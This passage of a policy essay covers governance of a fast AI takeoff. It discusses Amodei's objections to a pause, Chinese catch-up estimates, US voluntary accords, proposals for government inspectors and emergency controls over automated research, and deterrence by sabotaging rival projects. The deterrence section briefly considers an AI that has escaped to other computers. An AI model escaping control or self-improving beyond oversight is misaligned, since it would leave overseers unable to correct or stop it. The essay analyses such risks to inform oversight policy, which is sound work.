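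Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a complete pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build it safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his main objection is about China. Otherwise, he needs the other two reasons to justify continuing, and the safety claim most needs evidence.

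The objection about China may be weaker because a US slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. They learn from American models' answers, published research and leaked ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the American ones. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or automated research to use up a good part of the American lead, though not all of it. But a lead of about a year, even if it held, is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs.

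Other critics object to giving anyone the power to limit how fast AI develops. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's essay discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also argues that regulating the largest laboratories lets companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. His point about newcomers is a serious objection to a permanent licensing system, but a weaker one to a waiting period that applies only to companies with frontier models, since a new company without one would not have to wait.

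Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

### What governments would see

The US government's approach is largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

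Trump also signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their models 30 days before public release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. This may help officials find software flaws or prepare for misuse, but it comes too late for a fast takeoff because companies use their models internally before releasing them. In a takeoff lasting months, the model that officials were examining could already have helped build its successor.

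Legislation has moved slowly by comparison. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law and two members of Congress had their own bipartisan draft. Almost six months later, Amodei was still proposing an early outline of what a law should contain.

Chan and colleagues assume that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Their first priority is to let governments see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. The spending breakdown would help settle the dispute about returns to research. Governments could also place independent inspectors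 inside AI companies, as US regulators do at nuclear power stations.

The second priority is to be able to steer or restrain an explosion. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require automated research to run on isolated networks, and arrange with data centres to pause particular jobs in an emergency. They would also need ways to check that other countries were keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues share some of Le Pogam's concern, and warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

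The third priority is for society to adapt. Officials would learn to use AI safely so that they could make decisions faster, write emergency plans, and fund medical defences against new biological threats. Courts, legislatures and citizens would need good AI too, so that whoever controls the most powerful systems couldn't simply outmanoeuvre them.

These proposals depend less on an accurate forecast than the companies' thresholds do, since reporting and emergency plans are useful even if takeoff is slow. But they won't help much if takeoff begins before governments adopt them. Inspectors need time to learn what a company's normal research looks like before they can recognise anything abnormal.

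### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence. They expect a state that sees a rival close to overwhelming power to sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If every state knows that racing will provoke sabotage, none should expect to win the race.

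The plan assumes that a fast takeoff gives its winner decisive power. If a six-month lead brought only slightly better products and weapons, few governments would risk a war to prevent it. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one and tempt rivals to strike first.

Deterrence becomes harder as takeoff gets faster. A nuclear power can detect a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion could begin with a software change in an ordinary-looking data centre. If a state needs two months to discover the project and another month to agree on a response, it can stop a takeoff that lasts a year but not one that lasts ten weeks. Knowing this, it might attack at the first suspicion. The threat of attack is most useful when a takeoff is slow enough to detect but fast enough to frighten governments, and nobody knows how wide that range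 is.

Deterrence also works poorly against a company that doesn't think it is racing for power, or against an AI that has already escaped to other computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that states should make clear whether and how they would respond to a rival's expansion of automated research, set up ways to share information about incidents, and rehearse crises in war games. Being clear about their responses would at least make an attack based on a misunderstanding less likely. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

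### Hardly anyone plans for physical control

None of these plans prepares in any detail for an AI that can arrange matter precisely. Shah and colleagues consider AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement, but has no threshold for robotics or manufacturing.

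Anthropic comes closer, because in its threshold for automated research it names robotics, energy and weapons development as fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now it tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and probably better suited to AI's current strengths. It also argues that faster AI research could make all the other dangers develop quickly. Starting there is sensible, but the company could miss an early advance in physical engineering.

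Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing as a possible benefit of an intelligence explosion. Their proposals address physical danger mainly through medical defences and oversight of data centres, and don't include monitoring the laboratories and suppliers an AI would need to build new kinds of machines.

Companies and governments can probably add this later if physical control takes years, but if it takes weeks, they would need to know beforehand which equipment matters and who sells it. Companies could start by tracking how many rounds of testing their models need to make a new physical design work. OpenAI already has some relevant data from its tests of GPT-6.2's proteins.
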